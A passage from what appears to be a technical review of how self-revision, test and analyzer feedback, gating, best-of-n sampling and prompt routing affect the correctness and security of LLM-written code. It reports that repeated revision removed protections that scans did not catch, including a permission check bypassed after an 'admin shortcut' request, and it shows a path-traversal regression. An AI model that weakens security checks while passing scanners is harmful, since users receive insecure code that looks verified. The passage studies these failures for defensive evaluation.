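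The abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the paper doesn't give the baseline. It can't be the starting programs, because they had no known vulnerabilities and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The average number of vulnerabilities per program is easier to interpret. It was 2.1 in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three.

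Ten starting programs are too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere. The study's regression treats all 400 revised programs as independent, although each chain of revisions builds on one of the same ten originals. The study ran only one chain for each combination of program and prompt, and tested only one model. Because the original programs were secure, the vulnerability count also couldn't fall. The study is therefore good evidence that repeated, unreviewed revision can damage secure code, but it doesn't contradict the gains from one round of RCI on flawed drafts.

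A larger experiment had similar results. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise 24 Python and Java programs for ten rounds with similar kinds of request. In 42 of the 96 chains of revisions, the analyzer Semgrep reported more problems at the end than at the start. This again happened most often with feature requests (52.8% of chains), and least often with security requests (28.6%). Each kind of request should have 24 chains, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of them, so the exact figures are uncertain.

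### Why a model's own review isn't enough

A model that misreads a task will probably repeat the mistake when it reviews its code. In the mathematics experiments by Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and accuracy rose by at most 0.2 points for any model. Gains exceeded 5% when an outside source identified the wrong answers. On reasoning tasks, Kim and colleagues stopped the revision loop as soon as the answer matched the known solution. Without that check, their method, RCI, equaled the plain prompt on half the benchmarks and did worse on the rest.

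Security is a partial exception. The models that Blain and Noiseux tested recognized most of their own flawed programs when asked to review them. A security review covers something the original request left out, while a correctness review mostly repeats the original task. This may be why RCI reduces vulnerabilities but doesn't make programs more correct.

Asking for improvements also suggests that something is wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty versions of more than 700 programs. The models often rejected correct code, and more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that such prompts led to unnecessary and incorrect changes. Having the model list the requirements and then check the code against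 each one reduced the problem.

The better the drafts are, the more this bias costs. Let p be the share of drafts that work, r the chance that a revision repairs a faulty draft, and b the chance that it breaks a working one:

share working after revision = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × r

Asking a model to revise its code helps only if the model fixes more wrong drafts than it breaks correct ones. This happens when (1 − p) × r is greater than p × b, where p is the share of first drafts that are correct, r is the chance that revision fixes a wrong draft, and b is the chance that it breaks a correct one. GPT-4o mini's first drafts are correct 86.77% of the time, so r must be more than about 6.6 times b. For a model whose first drafts are correct 97% of the time, r must be more than about 32 times b.

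Finally, a rewrite can remove a protection that no test covers. Suppose the next request is to make the upload function faster, and the model drops the calls to `resolve()`:

```python
path = UPLOADS / name
if not path.is_relative_to(UPLOADS):
    raise ValueError("outside the upload folder")
```

The check still rejects `/etc/passwd`, but it lets `../../etc/passwd` through again because `is_relative_to` only compares the parts of the path and doesn't interpret `../`. The code still looks right, and tests with ordinary file names wouldn't reveal the change.

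### Revising from test failures

A failing test gives the model an input for which its program is known to be wrong, which the model's own review does not. Programs that already pass the tests are left alone, so revision can't break them. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), the first round of repair raised the HumanEval scores of seven models by 2.4 to 9.8 points. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

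Some of this gain may simply come from having a second attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared real test feedback with a placebo in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no significant difference. For the two smaller models, a fresh attempt worked better than one made after seeing the failed program, by more than six points. Larger models may make better use of feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) notes that most evidence in its favor comes from stronger models or models trained to use it. (With equal numbers of calls, *Beyond Passing Tests* found that choosing among several fresh programs did at least as well as self-refinement.)

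Tests that the model writes itself are a weaker guide. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) warns that they tend to share the errors of the code they test.

### Revising from analyzer reports

Lunghi and colleagues tested several ways of giving a model an analyzer's alerts. One, called FDSP, gives the model the finished program and Bandit's report and asks for fixes. Another, Steering, runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. When Semgrep raises an alert, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

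With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, FDSP raised the secure-and-correct rate from 52.5% to 66.2% and Steering raised it to 64.4%. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyzer, so most of the gain didn't depend on the alerts. Steering used 1.7 times as many output tokens as the plain prompt, while Self-Refine used 18.3 times as many. Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method. They could sometimes swap one XML library for a safer one, but often broke the program when a fix required restructuring the code.

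An analyzer can't help with flaws it doesn't detect. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with security tests, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. A wrong alert can do more damage than a missed flaw. The BaxBench tasks require a server to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep flags that setting. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. With FDSP, the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench programs that worked fell from 65.9% to 2.4%.

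### When a gate doesn't prevent degradation

A gate is stricter than a report because it rejects any revision that fails a check. Chen and colleagues compared several gates over ten rounds with GPT-5 nano. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code for weakened protections that analyzers don't look for, such as missing permission checks. The table shows the share of chains that ended up worse than they started:

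| Method | Worse according to Semgrep | Worse according to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Semgrep gate | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Both gates | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Full system | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The Semgrep gate eliminated only the degradation that Semgrep's rules detect. In one chain, a request for an administrator shortcut led to code that bypassed the permission check and matched no rule.

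Chen and colleagues conclude that the gate made hidden degradation worse, perhaps because passing a scan led the model to attempt larger changes, but the evidence for this is weak. If each method ran on 96 chains, hidden degradation occurred in 20 chains with the gate and 12 without it, a difference with a p-value of about 0.12. The total amount of code changed was almost the same with and without the gate, and using both gates brought the rate back to 12.5%. It is safer to conclude that the gate failed to prevent the damage.

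The full system also records security-critical functions and checks, and rejects revisions that remove them. It did much better, but it completed only 77% of the requested revisions, so some of its advantage may come from changing less code.

### When to stop and what to run again

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats each round as a purchase that is worthwhile only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of another call. For code, the cost includes the risk of breaking something that works. These rules keep that risk low:

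1. Save the draft and run the functional and security tests before asking for any revision. If everything passes, don't ask for general improvements.
2. Request one specific change per round, and give the model the failing input or the missing requirement. Allow it to answer that no change is needed.
3. Before passing on an analyzer alert, check that it doesn't contradict the task. An instruction to ignore conflicting alerts isn't enough.
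4. After each round, run all the tests again, not just the one that failed. Include attacks that earlier versions blocked and valid but unusual inputs, then run the analyzer.
5. Read the deleted and changed lines. Look for lost input checks, permission checks, error handling and parameterized queries, and add a test for any protection that has none.
6. If something that worked has stopped working, return to the last good version instead of asking the model to repair the new one.
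7. Stop as soon as the tests pass and the review can't name an input that causes a failure. Waiting for the code to stop changing may take forever. Tony and colleagues dropped one strategy because its output still varied after five rounds.
8. Without new outside evidence, stop after two rounds at most. For GPT-4o mini, a third round of RCI removed no further vulnerabilities. Shukla and colleagues allow three rounds before a person must review the code, but the programs in their study already had vulnerabilities by then.

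## Choosing a prompt under a fixed budget

A strategy that drafts, criticizes and rewrites code may use four model calls where a plain prompt uses one. If a tester compares it with a single plain attempt, any gain could come from the extra calls rather than the strategy. The fair baseline is best-of-4, which generates four programs from the plain prompt and uses a rule to select one.

### What four plain attempts can do

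Suppose a plain prompt solves every task in a set with probability 0.6, and an elaborate strategy with four calls solves 70% of the tasks. Four independent plain attempts include at least one correct program with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 0.97. Selecting one at random gives 60% again, while a perfect rule would give 97%. To match the elaborate strategy, the rule needs to capture only about 27% of that difference:

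(0.70 − 0.60) / (0.974 − 0.60) ≈ 0.27

Repeated attempts help less on real tasks. A model may solve some tasks every time and others never, in which case repeated attempts add nothing. The value of four attempts therefore has to be measured.

*Beyond Passing Tests* includes such an experiment by its author, Prashank Kadam, on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. It compared three strategies with the plain prompt:

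- **Quality instruction:** the prompt names the quality to improve, such as maintainability or security.
- **Structured plan:** the model writes a plan and then the code in the same answer.
- **Self-Refine:** four calls pay for a draft and one full round of criticism and rewriting.

With four calls, the first two strategies generated four programs each. The same rule then selected one program for each of these strategies and one for the plain prompt. It discarded programs that failed the examples in the task description and chose the remaining program with the fewest analyzer findings, weighted by type. It did not use the hidden tests that determined the score.

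### The prompt on its own

One call produces only one output to use, so any difference beyond chance comes from the prompt. The table shows maintainability issues per 1,000 lines and secure-and-correct rates on CWEval. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the plain prompt.

| Model | Issues, plain | Issues, quality instruction | Issues, plan | CWEval, plain | CWEval, quality instruction | CWEval, plan |
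|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 26.6* | 26.9* | 74.9% | 66.0%* | 74.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 33.2* | 37.2* | 45.0% | 43.8% | 44.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 33.6* | 27.8 | 49.5% | 60.9%* | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 32.9* | 35.1* | 47.3% | 46.3% | 39.8% |

"Significant" here means the difference exceeds half the width of a 95% interval. Kadam calculated the intervals for comparisons with best-of-4 and reused them for comparisons with the single plain call, so borderline results in this table are uncertain.

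The quality instruction increased maintainability issues in code from all four models, by 3.99 to 7.11 per 1,000 lines. The programs were also 9–14% longer, so issues per program rose too. However, two language models rated the code almost equally readable with and without the instruction, so the extra issues may be minor.

On CWEval, the same instruction lowered Opus's average score over three runs by 8.8 points and raised Gemma 4 31B's by 11.4. All three Opus runs with the instruction scored lower than all three without it, so randomness between runs is unlikely to explain the drop. Because the score combines function and security, it doesn't show whether Opus's programs became less correct, less secure, or both.

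### The prompt and the selection rule together

The quality instruction alone raised the number of issues in Opus's code from 21.4 to 26.6 per 1,000 lines. Selection with four calls then reduced it to 20.0, slightly below the 21.4 for a single plain call. The same selection applied to plain programs reduced the number to 15.3.

This count favors selection, because the rule uses findings from the same analyzers. BaxBench is a more independent test because it doesn't use analyzers. These are its secure-and-correct rates, with an asterisk for scores significantly below best-of-4:

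| Model | One plain call | Best-of-4, plain | Quality instruction, four calls | Plan, four calls | Self-Refine, four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.5% | 60.5% | 55.1%* | 54.7%* | 59.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.4% | 34.0% | 28.6%* | 27.5%* | 28.5%* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.0% | 40.1% | 36.1%* | 35.0%* | 35.0%* |
| Gemma 4 26B | 30.2% | 37.1% | 33.6% | 31.6%* | 33.7% |

Best-of-4 was significantly better than one plain call on the three open models. No other strategy was significantly better than one plain call on any model, although the others used about as much of the budget as best-of-4.

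Results on CWEval are less consistent across models. Opus scored 66.9% with the quality instruction and four calls, significantly below both a single plain call (74.9%) and best-of-4 (78.2%). Gemma 4 31B scored 58.9% with the same instruction and number of calls, significantly above a single call (49.5%) but not significantly above best-of-4 (55.4%).

Larger budgets change the picture again:

| Calls | Opus, plain | Opus, quality instruction | Gemma 4 31B, plain | Gemma 4 31B, quality instruction |
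|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 66.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 66.9% | 55.4% | 58.9% |
| 8 | 74.4% | 77.9% | 51.8% | 59.8% |
| 16 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 46.7% | 55.5% |

The security request's loss on Opus disappears at eight calls. Its lead on Gemma becomes significant again at eight and sixteen calls, partly because the plain prompt's score falls. A security request can therefore be worth testing on a particular model even though it doesn't help in general.

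The fall in Gemma's plain score shows that generating more programs can make the selected one worse. Kadam suggests that, with more programs to choose from, the selection rule more often picks a minimal one that passes the visible examples but fails the hidden tests. Adding visible tests would probably help more than generating more programs.

### Whole repositories

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in which an agent changes a software project, and the budget here is the number of complete agent runs. Opus scored 75.2% with one plain run and 68.2% with a structured plan and four runs, a significant drop. It scored 71.9% when the rule selected among four plain runs. The 3.7-point gap between the two four-run scores isn't significant, so the plan may have caused only part of the drop or none of it.

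DeepSeek V4.1-Flash rose from 71.6% to 75.9% with the plan. Four plain runs reached 74.3%, which leaves 1.6 points for the plan itself. There is no confidence interval for this model, but on the four main models a difference had to exceed 4.5 to 6.7 points to be significant, so even the full 4.3-point gain could be due to chance.

These are the averages over all thirteen models:

| Strategy with four runs | Change from one plain run, points | Change from best-of-4, points | Models that beat best-of-4 |
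|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, plain | +0.8 | | |
| Quality instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Structured plan | −1.2 | −2.0 | 4 |
| Self-Refine | −1.4 | −2.2 | 1 |

Even best-of-4 gained less than a point while using four times as many runs. One plain run is therefore a sensible default for repository tasks, unless the project has good tests for picking the best attempt.

### Why losses on HumanEval+ vanish on new contests

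Gemma 4 31B shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. These are its pass@1 scores:

| Benchmark | One plain call | Best-of-4, plain | Plan, four calls | Self-Refine, four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, February–April 2025 | 69.9% | 74.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |
| Contests since July 2026 | 27.7% | 29.1% | 30.6% | 26.2% |

The plan scored 8.5 points lower than best-of-4 on HumanEval+ and 9.8 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Both differences are significant, but the 1.5-point gain on new contests isn't. The plan already lowered the HumanEval+ score by 8.1 points with a single call, so the selection rule didn't cause most of the loss there.

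Kadam considers two explanations for the ten-point fall, memorized solutions and a baseline close to the maximum. The second seems too weak, because a high baseline limits gains but wouldn't cause a fall this large, and the baseline varied by only about 1.3 points between runs.

Difficulty could also explain the result, because HumanEval+ tasks are easy for this model and may not need a plan. Testing the model on new, easy tasks would separate this explanation from memorization. The contests also can't rule out small losses, since only differences of about six points or more would have been significant.

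### Choosing a prompt for each task

If a prompt helps on some tasks and hurts on others, software could choose one for each task. Ghoshal and colleagues built a router that chooses among the plain prompt and the eleven comments from their experiments. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the task with the plain prompt but doesn't write any code yet.
2. A small neural network takes the activations from an early layer and scores each of the twelve prompts by how likely it is to succeed.
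3. The model writes the program with the highest-scoring prompt.

The router chooses a prompt in 84 milliseconds, while writing a program takes about 2.6 seconds. Training the router takes more computation because each training task must be tried with all twelve prompts, which comes to 984 programs for half of HumanEval. The router also needs access to the model's activations, which commercial APIs generally don't provide.

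On the other half of HumanEval, the router solved 53.7% of tasks with the instruction-tuned 1.5B Qwen model, compared with 47.6% for the plain prompt and 56.1% for the best single prompt. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, the router beat the plain prompt in only four and never beat the best single prompt.

Ghoshal and colleagues emphasize that the router was statistically indistinguishable from the best single prompt in seven of the eight comparisons, but 82 to 250 test tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good. The results needed to train the router would also let a user pick a good single prompt directly.

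Choosing the best of the twelve prompts for each task would have solved about 78% of these HumanEval tasks. Having twelve attempts also raises that figure, so it doesn't show that each task has a prompt that suits it. The fair comparison would be with twelve programs sampled from the plain prompt with some randomness.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation*, choose the prompt by task difficulty instead. In their system, RoutingGen, Qwen3-8B labels each task simple or complex. Simple tasks get a prompt with three worked examples. For complex tasks, the model first writes the inputs, the outputs, the main idea of the algorithm and its running time, then writes the code in a second call.

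| Model writing the code, MBPP | Worked examples only | Always plan | RoutingGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 68.7% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 73.4% | 71.2% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.2% | 80.7% | 90.2% |

Routing avoided a large loss from planning on DeepSeek-V3, but it was barely better than worked examples on these tasks. Across six benchmarks, routing's average gain over worked examples was 5.5 points for DeepSeek-V3, 2.2 for Qwen and 0.5 for DeepSeek-Coder. Some of this gain may come from the temperature setting, which was 0 for code written after a plan and 0.8 for code written from worked examples.

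RoutingGen used 46.37% fewer tokens on average than planning for every task. The results don't include a token count for using worked examples for every task, which would probably be lower than RoutingGen's.

The difficulty labels may not matter much either. When GPT-4o replaced Qwen3-8B as the classifier, 22.6% of the HumanEval labels changed, but DeepSeek-Coder's score fell only from 73.5% to 73.0%. For that model, worked examples and planning produce similar scores, so there is little to gain from choosing between them.

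### Optimizing a security prompt

Another option is to pay once for a better prompt and then use it for every request. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, automate this for security:

1. A language model writes ordinary coding tasks based on the 25 most dangerous CWEs, without mentioning attacks. The system keeps the tasks for which the model under test writes code that Semgrep flags.
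2. A language model repeatedly rewrites these tasks to create more varied ones. If the current task leads to flagged code with probability p and the new one with probability q, the system accepts the new one with probability min(1, q/p). For example, it accepts a fall from 40% to 20% half of the time.
3. An optimizer called GEPA searches for a system prompt that reduces the findings. GPT-5.4 reads the flagged programs and the reported lines, proposes changes to the prompt, and the optimizer keeps the versions that work best.

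On new tasks, the optimized prompts reduced the share of programs with a finding by up to 48%, and about as many programs still passed their tests. They also helped on 203 requests based on real sessions with coding agents. When models could retry until Semgrep found nothing, a few attempts with the optimized prompt left fewer flagged tasks than 30 attempts with the ordinary prompts.

Semgrep both guided the optimization and measured the result, so these figures may overstate the gain in security. The ordinary security prompts were also short and gave no detailed mitigations. The experiments covered only Python, and a prompt optimized for one model may not work for another.

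Kadam tested SecureForge on Gemma 4 31B with benchmarks that don't rely on Semgrep:

| Strategy | Calls per task | CWEval, secure and correct | LiveCodeBench, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 47.9% | 69.9% |
| SecureForge | 1.85 | 52.9% | 63.1% |
| Best-of-2, plain | 2 | 55.4% | 71.2% |

SecureForge's gain on CWEval was borderline significant, while its loss on LiveCodeBench was significant. Best-of-2 did better on both. The experiment used a single mid-sized model, so the result may differ for the stronger models on which Einstein and colleagues reported some of their best results. But the result fits the same experiment's wider comparison of 66 published techniques. Only one significantly beat best-of-n on its main target, no more than expected by chance, and 22 did significantly worse.

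Einstein and colleagues put the average cost of optimization at $150, but their figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million give $750. If one model call costs two cents and the optimized prompt makes a second attempt at each request unnecessary, the optimization pays for itself after 7,500 requests at the lower cost or 37,500 at the higher one.

### A decision procedure

1. Start with a plain prompt that contains every detail the program needs, including any protection you already know about. For the upload function, that means rejecting paths outside the folder.
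2. Collect recent tasks from your own work, with functional and security tests, and set half of them aside. Run the prompt once on each task in the other half. If the secure-and-correct rate is good enough, stop here.
3. Read the failures before changing the strategy. Add missing facts to the prompt, raise the output limit if answers are cut off, and state the mitigation if the code has a known weakness. If the algorithm is wrong, try more reasoning effort or a stronger model.
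4. Set the most you are willing to spend per task, in tokens as well as calls. Spend it first on several plain attempts and select one with tests that are separate from those used for scoring. Unlike rounds of revision, these attempts can run at the same time.
5. Check that the selected programs really beat a single attempt. If they don't, improve the tests or go back to one call.
6. Try one elaborate strategy at the same budget and with the same selection rule. If it works with a single call, test it that way too, so that you can see what the prompt contributes.
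7. Keep the strategy only if a paired test on the tasks you set aside shows a higher secure-and-correct rate. If the result is unclear, use the cheaper prompt.
8. Consider a router or an optimized prompt only if you have enough requests to recover the cost. Compare a router with the best single prompt, and an optimized prompt with one that states the mitigations.
9. Repeat the comparison when you change models, because the same instruction can help one model and harm another.
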